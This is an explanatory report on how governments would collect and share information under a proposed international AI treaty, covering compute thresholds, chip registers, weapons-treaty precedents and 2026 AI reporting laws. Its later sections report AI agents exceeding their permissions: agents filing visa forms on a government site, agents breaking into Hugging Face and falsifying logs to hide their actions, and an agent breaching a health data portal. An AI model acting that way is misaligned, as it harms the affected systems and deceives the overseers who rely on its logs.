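# Information collection and intelligence sharing under an international AI treaty

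## What treaty partners would need to know about each other's AI work

Governments that had agreed to limit AI development under an international treaty would check on one another by collecting information and sharing intelligence. Researchers have drafted several such treaties since 2023. No treaty limiting frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose systems) was in force in December 2026.

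Suppose two rival countries agree that nobody under their control will train an AI model above a certain size. Each would need to know whether the other is secretly training one anyway. This is hard to tell from outside. Training means running a very large number of calculations on specialised chips, usually in a data centre, and a data centre doing forbidden training looks much like one that serves a chatbot. A government that can't find out has a reason to start a secret project of its own, so the agreement could collapse even if nobody had been cheating at the start.

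### Three draft texts

The shortest draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), comes from the AI company Conjecture. It would ban AI systems whose training takes more than a fixed amount of computation. Each country would report how many advanced chips it has in large concentrations, and where. Miotti's summary of Article 5 also mentions sharing information about risks with other signatories, but the article itself covers only enforcement, hardware reports and outside investigators. Articles IV and VIII contain the sharing duties. Article IV would have countries exchange what they learn from monitoring AI development, and Article VIII would set up a hotline between leaders and require countries to report dangerous projects and suspected cheating. The draft leaves the enforcing agency to later negotiation. Reports of suspected dangerous projects would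 go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has written two fuller texts. It published the first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). A conference in which each member country has one vote would set policy, and a 15-member Executive Council would approve inspections by majority vote. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five of the council's seats, and elected countries would hold the other ten.

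MIRI's technical governance team then redesigned the scheme around two countries. In its draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the Executive Council initially includes only the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agreement's technical arm.

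Both MIRI texts propose an Information Consolidation division that would collect reports from countries and individuals, but they differ on who would see reports of declared training runs. The ISIA would keep these reports to itself unless it concluded that a run broke the treaty, while the CTB would routinely pass them to the US and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues expect each of these governments to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they rely heavily on each side's own checks. This would disadvantage other members, who would depend more on what those two governments chose to show them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and they call their numerical limits guesses.

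### Measuring a forbidden model

Ideally, a ban would be based on what a model can do. All three drafts count computation instead, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication.

Under MIRI's texts, a training run below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the country would have to report the run in advance, obtain approval and accept monitoring. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal, with a lower limit of 10^23 for further training of models that existed before the treaty. Miotti's ban also starts at 10^24, with regulation from 10^21, but it counts 32-bit operations. MIRI counts 16-bit equivalents or the total in whatever format the developer uses, whichever is higher, so the same figure can refer to runs of different sizes in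 the two drafts. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at three times that amount.

The drafts measure hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Countries would have to declare every covered chip cluster, meaning a group of AI chips that sit together or share fast network links and total more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed this threshold by accident.

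The two kinds of limit are linked by how fast the chips can run. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheat would use 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast, and would keep the chips at half their peak speed. Each chip would then perform roughly 989 trillion useful operations per second, and sixteen would perform 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, 10^22 operations would take 7.3 days, and 10^24 would take a hundred times as long. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters, on the generous assumption that speed grows in proportion to the number of chips, and includes Scher and colleagues' views on finding such sites.

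| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably within reach of intelligence services |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |

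The row for 1,000 chips is the worrying one. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $31 million, which is very little for a state, and they could pass the prohibited threshold in under two weeks at a site that might not be detected.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

To be confident in a rival's compliance, a government would want to know where the rival's AI chips are and what they are computing. It would also want to know which training runs are under way, what researchers are working on, how capable the newest models are, and whether any of them has been involved in a serious incident. Very little of this is visible from outside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies data centres and chips as the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

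Large data centres are easy to spot because of their size and power draw, and the press often reports on them, but there may still be places to hide one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put undeclared servers on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them. It is still unclear whether anyone could build such a site at the scale frontier training requires.

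Treaty partners would need to know what the chips in a building are doing, as well as where the building is. The same hardware can run an existing model (inference) or train a new one, and Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to tell the two apart. Chips that could report on their own use might eventually replace some of those visits. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a version secure against covert cheating by a competent state, and they saw little progress in the following year. The details of a training run, such as its code, its data and the FLOP used so far, are in the developer's records.

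Research is even harder to monitor. A better training method may exist only in the heads and files of a few people, yet it can make a treaty's thresholds less effective by reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which this requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued for four years, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10^22, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. This is why both MIRI texts restrict research as well as training. The small size of the field helps verifiers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and believe the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds.

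A foreign government can test a released model's capabilities much as any customer can, but it can't test a model that the developer keeps in-house. Similarly, if an AI system does something dangerous inside a company's own network, the company may be the only one that knows about the incident.

### Four sources of information

In a declaration, a country formally reports on its own chips, data centres, training runs or research. The drafts would require some declarations on a fixed timetable. Declarations can cover nearly everything in the previous section, including what satellites can't detect. But a government that is cheating will leave that out, so a declaration mainly gives the other countries specific claims to check.

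Monitoring and inspection put people or instruments at the site. The draft treaty lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The agency could also rerun declared work at its own facility to check whether the declaration was accurate. These methods require a known site. For suspected sites, the drafts provide for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits based on specific evidence.

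National technical means are a country's own remote collection methods, such as satellites and signals interception. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START explicitly permitted their use and forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. MIRI's texts contain the same promise and ban deliberate concealment, but they also count cyber capabilities among the permitted means. They protect only collection that is consistent with international law, so countries could still dispute whether they must tolerate a rival hacking into their data centres.

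The last source is people with inside knowledge, including employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who come forward, and researchers who agree to interviews. They may be the only source of information about small research projects. The draft treaty would void confidentiality contracts that stop people from reporting violations and require countries to offer whistleblowers asylum or humanitarian protection. Testimony is hard to check, though. The CIA and NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

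*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares how eight proposals would look for hidden chips. Six would use satellites and five would protect whistleblowers, while only two mention cyber or signals intelligence and only two would monitor where researchers work. Satellites, the most common method, work best against the largest sites. The paper finds that the proposals overlap considerably, but it does not test whether their measures would still work as the amount of computation worth hiding shrinks.

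### Who would do the collecting at home

Three kinds of domestic institution could supply this information, each with abilities the others lack. Regulators can legally require companies to report their chip clusters and hand over sales records, and can penalise those who refuse. AI safety institutes, such as the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre CAISSI (known until autumn 2026 as CAISI), have the technical skill to test advanced models and interpret the results, but they usually can't compel companies to provide them. Security services can collect information covertly, including in countries where no regulator's orders have force.

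Scher and colleagues divide part of the search for data centres by size. They think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, domestic authorities would search using their legal powers while CTB inspectors observed. This could work well against a company that hides chips from its own government, but it is much weaker when the government is hiding them, because the searchers work for that government. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and fall back on foreign intelligence and challenge inspections. By their own estimates, that backup is least certain for clusters of about 1,000 chips and fewer.

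MIRI's texts would also have each country create or empower an agency to stay in touch with researchers working near the forbidden areas, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. Each country would need a national authority to gather its treaty reports and deal with the international body, and the same agency could do both jobs.

### What exists in 2026

The nearest thing to an AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024), which does not limit computation or capabilities. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. By October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan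 but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

The convention can take effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and a further wait of at least three months. The EU is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. Even if the missing ratifications had arrived in December 2026, the convention could not have taken effect before April 2027. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives two likely reasons for the delay: ratification can require parliamentary votes and new domestic rules, and entry into force would set up a conference of the parties to oversee implementation. Governments already get some credit for signing, which places little burden on them.

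The convention offers very little help in catching a secret training run, although the think tank GPPi (2026) calls it an important move from voluntary principles to enforceable global standards. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use, a category that would include a forbidden model early in its development. The research exclusion does not override Article 25, under which parties exchange relevant information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. But they do so only "as appropriate", and their regular reports cover how they apply the convention, with no duty to list chips or training runs.

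Other arrangements are voluntary. AlgeriaTech lists the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the G7's Hiroshima process among those that create no legal obligations. The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026. The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* that the European Parliament passed a resolution in November by 405 votes to 133. Among other things, the resolution called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

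## What each country would declare to the international body

Both MIRI texts would require each country to tell the international body where its AI chips are, and to report larger training runs before they start. Scher and colleagues point to an earlier example of governments exchanging such inventories, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties listed their capital ships by tonnage and promised to notify one another when they replaced one. Battleships took too long to build for a navy to finish one between reports, but a data centre can train a large AI model in days. The value of a declaration therefore depends partly on how its deadlines compare with the speed of the hardware.

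### The chip register

Under the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every covered chip cluster in its territory, move the chips into facilities it had declared to the ISIA, and hand over a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". Countries would update it at least every 90 days. Under the draft agreement, both deadlines are the same, but the register would go to the CTB.

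Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, as long as their owners accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to put their chips in a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher's team doesn't consider this a great burden, because cloud customers already work that way. Both drafts suggest inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

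A cluster can span several buildings. If someone put 16 H100s in each of four offices and trained a single model across all of them, the country would have to declare the 64 chips as a covered cluster. The draft agreement would also cover any group of chips with more total memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), even if its computing speed was below the limit. This memory test is meant to make it harder to split a secret training run across many small sites. Both drafts forbid countries from breaking up a cluster to keep it off the register, or rotating loose chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

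Scher and colleagues consider an alternative, staggered timetable in which countries would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would give intelligence services time to build up their search for the smaller sites, but it would also give a cheating government longer to hide them.

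Between updates, a country would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips within its borders or abroad. The draft treaty would let the move go ahead as long as the ISIA had the chance to observe it, while the draft agreement would require the CTB's approval. Under both, a country that moved chips in an emergency would report the move as soon as it could.

Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the international body certified their destruction. Otherwise a country could write off 2,000 chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

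### Reports of training runs

Under the draft treaty, each country would have to report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, whether a company or the government was doing the training. The report would contain all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. ISIA staff would also get supervised, logged access to the training data, with safeguards against copying. If the access fell short, the ISIA could refuse the run. Developers may need to adjust a run while it is under way, so the ISIA would approve some small changes in advance, and the country would report each one when it happened.

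During the run, the ISIA could ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. It could also order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

If the ISIA did not respond to a report within 30 days, its silence would count as approval. This would give countries only a little protection against a slow agency, because the ISIA could extend the period as often as it liked by giving notice, and a country that objected could appeal only to the agency's director or the Executive Council. The rule also carries the risk that a new agency with a backlog might approve a run by default because nobody had read the report.

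Under the draft agreement, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the training facility and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. The report would include the code and all the training data, although inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. Inspectors would check the code against a whitelist of permitted techniques. An unlisted method would be grounds for stopping the run, and Scher and colleagues would treat it as evidence of forbidden research.

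This is a much stronger check, but it has a political drawback. Washington and Beijing could each block a legal training run in the other's territory, or in any third country that had joined, without having to give a reason. Both drafts allow exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. In the draft treaty, these need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, while in the draft agreement, Washington or Beijing could veto them.

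A country that discovered a run above the limits would have to stop it and report it. Other duties have no timetable. The international body could require data centre operators to declare what their chips are working on. Countries would also have to let the body review some permitted research and pass on reports of accidental discoveries in forbidden areas.

### How the deadlines compare with the hardware

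Chips in real training runs fall short of their peak speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data. At 40% of peak speed, a data centre with 2,000 H100s performs 2,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 operations per second, or about 7.9 × 10^17. The table compares this data centre with sixteen H100s, the largest group that a country would not have to declare.

| Training run | 16 H100s | 2,000 H100s |
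|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (reports begin) | 18 days | 3.5 hours |
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP (legal if approved) | 2.5 years | 7.3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban begins) | 5 years | 14.6 days |

The larger cluster could pass the prohibited threshold in about 15 days, so it could complete six such runs between register updates. The register would still be accurate, because it lists chips but not how they are used. Only the inspectors and instruments at the site could detect the violation. The same cluster would reach the 10^23 limit on further training of older models in 35 hours.

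The first 120 days would be a particular weakness because the training ban would already apply, but the international body might not yet have a register showing that the 2,000-chip cluster existed. In that time, the cluster could perform about 8 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

Sixteen H100s could reach the reporting threshold in 18 days without appearing on any register. The owner would still have to report the run, but nobody would be monitoring the chips. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because those chips would take years to reach 10^24, and AI chips typically last only a few years.

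A more determined cheat would use many small groups of chips. At 40% of peak speed, about 325 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is 21 groups of sixteen, which would have cost roughly $10 million in 2025. If the groups worked together, they would legally be one covered cluster, but each site would be small enough to be hard to find. The main obstacle is that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so spreading a run across distant sites would slow it down. Both drafts restrict research into better ways to train across distant sites.

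Even a fully declared run can be hard to check from the outside. Suppose a country reports a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on its 2,000 H100s. The register gives the number of chips, and power meters show that they were busy for 7.3 days, which fits the report if the chips used 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. With 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which Scher's team assumes in its own estimates, the same chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^24 operations in the same time, and the run would be illegal. To rule this out, inspectors would need to see the code, which specifies the number format, or rerun part of the work.

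### Chemical weapons declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties. It requires countries to make declarations and provides for inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Countries have declared 97 production facilities under it, and Scher and colleagues report that the OPCW has verified the destruction of most of them.

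Syria has been the system's hardest test. It joined in 2013, under Western pressure over alleged poison gas attacks, and declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

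OPCW staff soon found gaps and contradictions in the rest of the declaration. They have raised 26 issues about it since 2014 and had resolved only seven by March 2026. The others involved potentially large quantities of undeclared chemical agents and munitions. The organisation also had information that more than 100 further locations might have been involved in the programme, roughly four times the number Syria declared.

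Its teams began visiting those locations only in March 2025, three months after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad. A year later they had visited more than 20 and concluded that Syria might have been required to declare at least four of them. The new authorities handed over about 50,000 pages of documents. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian military opened an investigation. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported in May that dozens of aerial bombs, rockets and other munitions had been found. The British government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions that August, but added that much remained to be done.

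Syria's false declaration was still useful to the OPCW because it gave staff specific statements to compare with other evidence. They found problems within about a year but could do much less about them. Syria kept its voting rights until 2021 and, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), got them back in July 2026 as a reward for cooperating.

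A similar delay would be far more damaging under an AI treaty. The OPCW had reason to doubt Syria for more than a decade before its teams began visiting the suspected sites, but a hidden cluster of 2,000 H100s could finish a prohibited training run in about two weeks. A trained model is also easier to move than old bombs, because its owner can copy the files elsewhere before inspectors arrive.

### Biological weapons reports

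The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, relies on reports that nobody verifies. Its parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion. These reports, known as confidence-building measures, now cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, publications, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

The convention has no counterpart to the OPCW, only a small support unit, which a 2022 conference expanded from three staff to four. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties (57%) had submitted the reports due on 15 April (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). In its guide *How to submit*, the unit tells countries that a late report is much better than none.

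Participation has been rising. CBW Events (2025), which covers the convention's meetings, counted 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, the latter from about 60% of the parties. Each country decides whether to make its own report public. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, calls the reports a promising tool but lists weaknesses including low participation, doubts about whether the contents are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many submissions.

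About two in five countries don't file a report, and most of them are presumably not hiding a weapons programme, so a missing report reveals very little. An AI treaty could do better, because relatively few countries own large numbers of advanced chips. If one of them missed a deadline, the others would notice and could reasonably ask why.

The convention's parties have been discussing stronger measures, including verification, in a working group since 2023, but have made little progress. At their annual meeting in December 2025, they could not agree even on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The working group's August 2026 session ended with a short procedural report, which CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes as similar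 to those from earlier sessions. The next session was due to open on 7 December 2026.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments unwilling to accept the full agreement could start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add stricter ones later. That may be the only politically realistic way to start. But the biological weapons reports also began as a modest first step, and nearly 40 years later the parties still haven't agreed on how to verify them.

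Making reports compulsory would not be enough either. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its parties to report on their trade in conventional weapons, but only 46 of the 118 parties filed their 2025 reports on time, according to Blick's *Inquiète, la Suisse observe l'opacité des ventes d'armes*. ATT Monitor, a monitoring group, judged 26 of the reports for 2024 sufficiently transparent, 23% of the number due. To pass, a report had to be public, sort the weapons by type, name the trading partners, give quantities or values, and make clear whether the figures were for authorisations or actual transfers. Some of the shortfall may be unintentional. The EU recommends technical assistance as well as political outreach to raise the reporting rate, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures*.

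### What makes a declaration checkable

A declaration is easiest to check when it contains details that someone else has also recorded. A list of 2,000 chip serial numbers is much easier to check than a statement that there are "about 2,000 chips at a site near the capital." An inspector can pick 50 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The international body can also search for the numbers in other countries' registers, in transfer notices and in the manufacturer's records.

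The drafts allow this kind of comparison at several points. For an international transfer of chips, the sending and receiving countries would both coordinate with the international body on the route, custody and receipt. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory until their installation in a declared cluster. For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues propose that governments use distributors' sales and financial records, and interview technicians who know how to build data centres. Governments would first have to obtain those records from the companies.

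The international body could compare these records to find out how many chips are unaccounted for. For example, suppliers' records might show that 10,000 H100s have gone to a country. If its register lists 7,500 and it holds destruction certificates for another 300, 2,200 are missing. They might be in legal groups of sixteen or fewer, but there would have to be at least 138 such groups, and the country should be able to name many of the owners. Or they might be together in one hidden building, where they could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days. The gap wouldn't prove that the country is cheating, but the international body could ask it where the 2,200 chips are.

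Supplier records are better at exposing large omissions from a country's register than at ruling out small ones, and even small omissions could matter. If a country had a million H100-equivalents, its register could be 99.8% complete and still leave out 2,000, which is enough for a prohibited training run in about two weeks. Ordinary mistakes, such as lost paperwork or chips that broke before the treaty began, could easily produce a gap of that size between the register and the supplier records.

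AI chip production is concentrated in a few companies, so an inspector could check one company's chip count against another's memory count. Scher's team notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate its membership, so the draft agreement proposes copying the arrangement for its nuclear facilities, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects through a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

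Supplier records are most convincing when the government that made the declaration does not control the supplier. China has a growing domestic supply chain, and a government that wanted to hide locally made chips could pressure the manufacturer to falsify its records too. For these chips, both drafts rely on monitoring inside the factories, and would require any factory that the international body could not monitor to stop making AI chips.

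## How governments would get information from AI companies

Private companies own most of the world's AI chips and carry out most large training runs, so a government would need their help to complete its declarations. The US-Chinese channel for AI incidents announced in September 2026 is a much smaller project, but it would also depend on companies, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. He told the US broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents.

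When the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, its parties had 30 days to declare the relevant parts of their chemical industries. The United States missed the deadline because no law required American chemical companies to give the government the information. Congress passed an implementation act in October 1998, the Commerce Department issued its rules at the end of 1999, and the United States submitted its industry declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2000, about three years late.

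Scher and colleagues cite the act and the rules as a precedent for making AI companies comply with a treaty. The dates suggest that governments should pass such laws before the treaty takes effect. Under the draft agreement, a country would have only 120 days to submit its first chip register.

### The route a chemical report takes

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other governments. Parties must also pass criminal laws that apply the treaty's bans to people and companies, because the treaty binds only states.

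The owner of an American factory that uses more than a tonne of thiodiglycol in a year must report the amount to the Commerce Department by 28 February of the next year. The chemical goes into some inks and dyes, but a weapons maker could turn it into mustard gas. Commerce combines the factory's figures with those from other plants, and the State Department, which serves as the US national authority, must send the declaration to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. OPCW inspectors can then visit the factory and compare its records and equipment with what the United States declared. If the owner fails to file or refuses to let the inspectors in, the US government imposes the penalty.

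An AI treaty could divide the work in the same way, between a regulator with legal power over companies and a national authority that handles international contacts. Suppose a company in California plans a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 2,000 H100s. It would report its code, data and FLOP estimate to the regulator, which could check the estimate against the company's entry in the chip register. The national authority would forward the report to the CTB, and US and Chinese inspectors would visit the site.

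The timetable for chemical reports would not work for AI, though. The factory's report can cover thiodiglycol it used 14 months earlier, while the training run would be over in about a week. The AI report would have to go through every office on the route before training began, and any office that was slow to read it would delay a legal project.

### What companies must report in 2026

In 2026 the Californian company would have nobody to send that report to, because current AI laws mainly cover dangerous incidents and the largest models.

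The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

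Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize for the office any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They matter for a treaty because they cover models that outsiders may not know exist.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives AI companies 72 hours to report an incident. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI, which publishes insurance research, quotes the only four items a report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use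 of a model. California requires the same four items.

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could catch false reports that a state office would file without checking.

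The EU's AI Act comes closest to a treaty declaration. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 FLOP of training, or of learning that it will. The act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk. Its developer must keep records that include the computation used, and must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The act sets no fixed deadline for these reports, but companies that have signed a voluntary code of practice have agreed to report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

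| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
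| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American fines reported by BillTrack50 and in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* are small for large AI developers. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in New York.

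The laws' thresholds are a bigger problem for a treaty than their fines. The thresholds in California and New York are 100 times the size of training run at which the MIRI drafts' ban would start, and 10,000 times the size at which monitoring would start. A company could train 50 models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, all of which the drafts would ban, without becoming a frontier developer in California. The EU's threshold is ten times that of the drafts' ban, and the EU act generally excludes models that a company never offers on the EU market. None of the three laws requires companies to list their chips.

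### Testing the definitions on the visa forms

What companies must report depends heavily on how an incident is defined, as a case in 2026 showed. During testing, AI agents made by Anthropic filled in visa applications on the US State Department's public website. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing American press reports, reports one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the agents did not break into its systems.

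California's law would almost certainly not have required a report, because twenty incomplete visa forms do not fit any item on its list of critical safety incidents. The list covers death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The only item that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

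The timing would have been a problem even under a broader definition. Anthropic found the incidents in late September, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. That was about four months after the first application. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report an incident. A treaty could address this by requiring developers to keep logs and review them at fixed intervals.

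Other cases would be harder to classify. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. That might count as deceiving the developer, but the exclusion for tests designed to provoke such behaviour could apply. Reporting would also depend on whether the risk of catastrophe had grown. The developer judges this first, and it has commercial reasons to decide that no report is due.

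Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach to California, the state would have had no clear way to tell Australia. The relevant section of SB 53, as published by the legal database CounselStack, lets the state share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. California must also weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing a report, and the law does not require it to inform the federal government.

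The public will learn even less, because the contents of the reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that the versions sent to the legislature may also leave out what companies call trade secrets. From 2027 the emergency office will publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes names. Foreign governments will be able to read it, but it may be a year out of date.

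EU law is more helpful because Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. This is close to the legal power a treaty would need, but an international body might not count as a regulator.

Each extra office also adds delay. Suppose a developer took the full 15 days California allows for reporting, and the state office, a federal agency and the national authority then took a week each. The report would reach the international body after 36 days. In that time, a cluster of 2,000 H100s could finish two prohibited training runs. The drafts would let individuals report directly to the international body, which would avoid part of this delay, but a company's own report would still pass through its government.

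### Washington's demand for reports

The US government briefly had a stronger reporting rule under President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) reports that developers began sending safety test results to the Commerce Department in January 2024. A spokesperson would not name the companies that had to comply.

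Biden's order also required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and the location and computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. That cluster threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, compared with the drafts' limit of 16, but the information reported was the same kind a chip register would hold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A treaty partner would therefore have good reason to want reporting duties in a statute, which a new president cannot revoke by order.

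Trump's policy has relied on voluntary promises. In spring 2026, he delayed an order that would have set up voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases because he did not want to endanger the US lead over China, and then issued a slimmer version, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In late September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a set of safety principles that Trump called "morally binding". Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* points out that the accord commits companies to find and fix safety problems but sets no requirement or deadline for reporting them to a regulator.

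On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. After the visa forms came to light, the Force said that notifying the government and repairing the damage was a national security duty. According to RMF24, it also said it would not tolerate late reports. The statement included no penalty for companies that did not report, and UA.News found no description of how anyone would check compliance.

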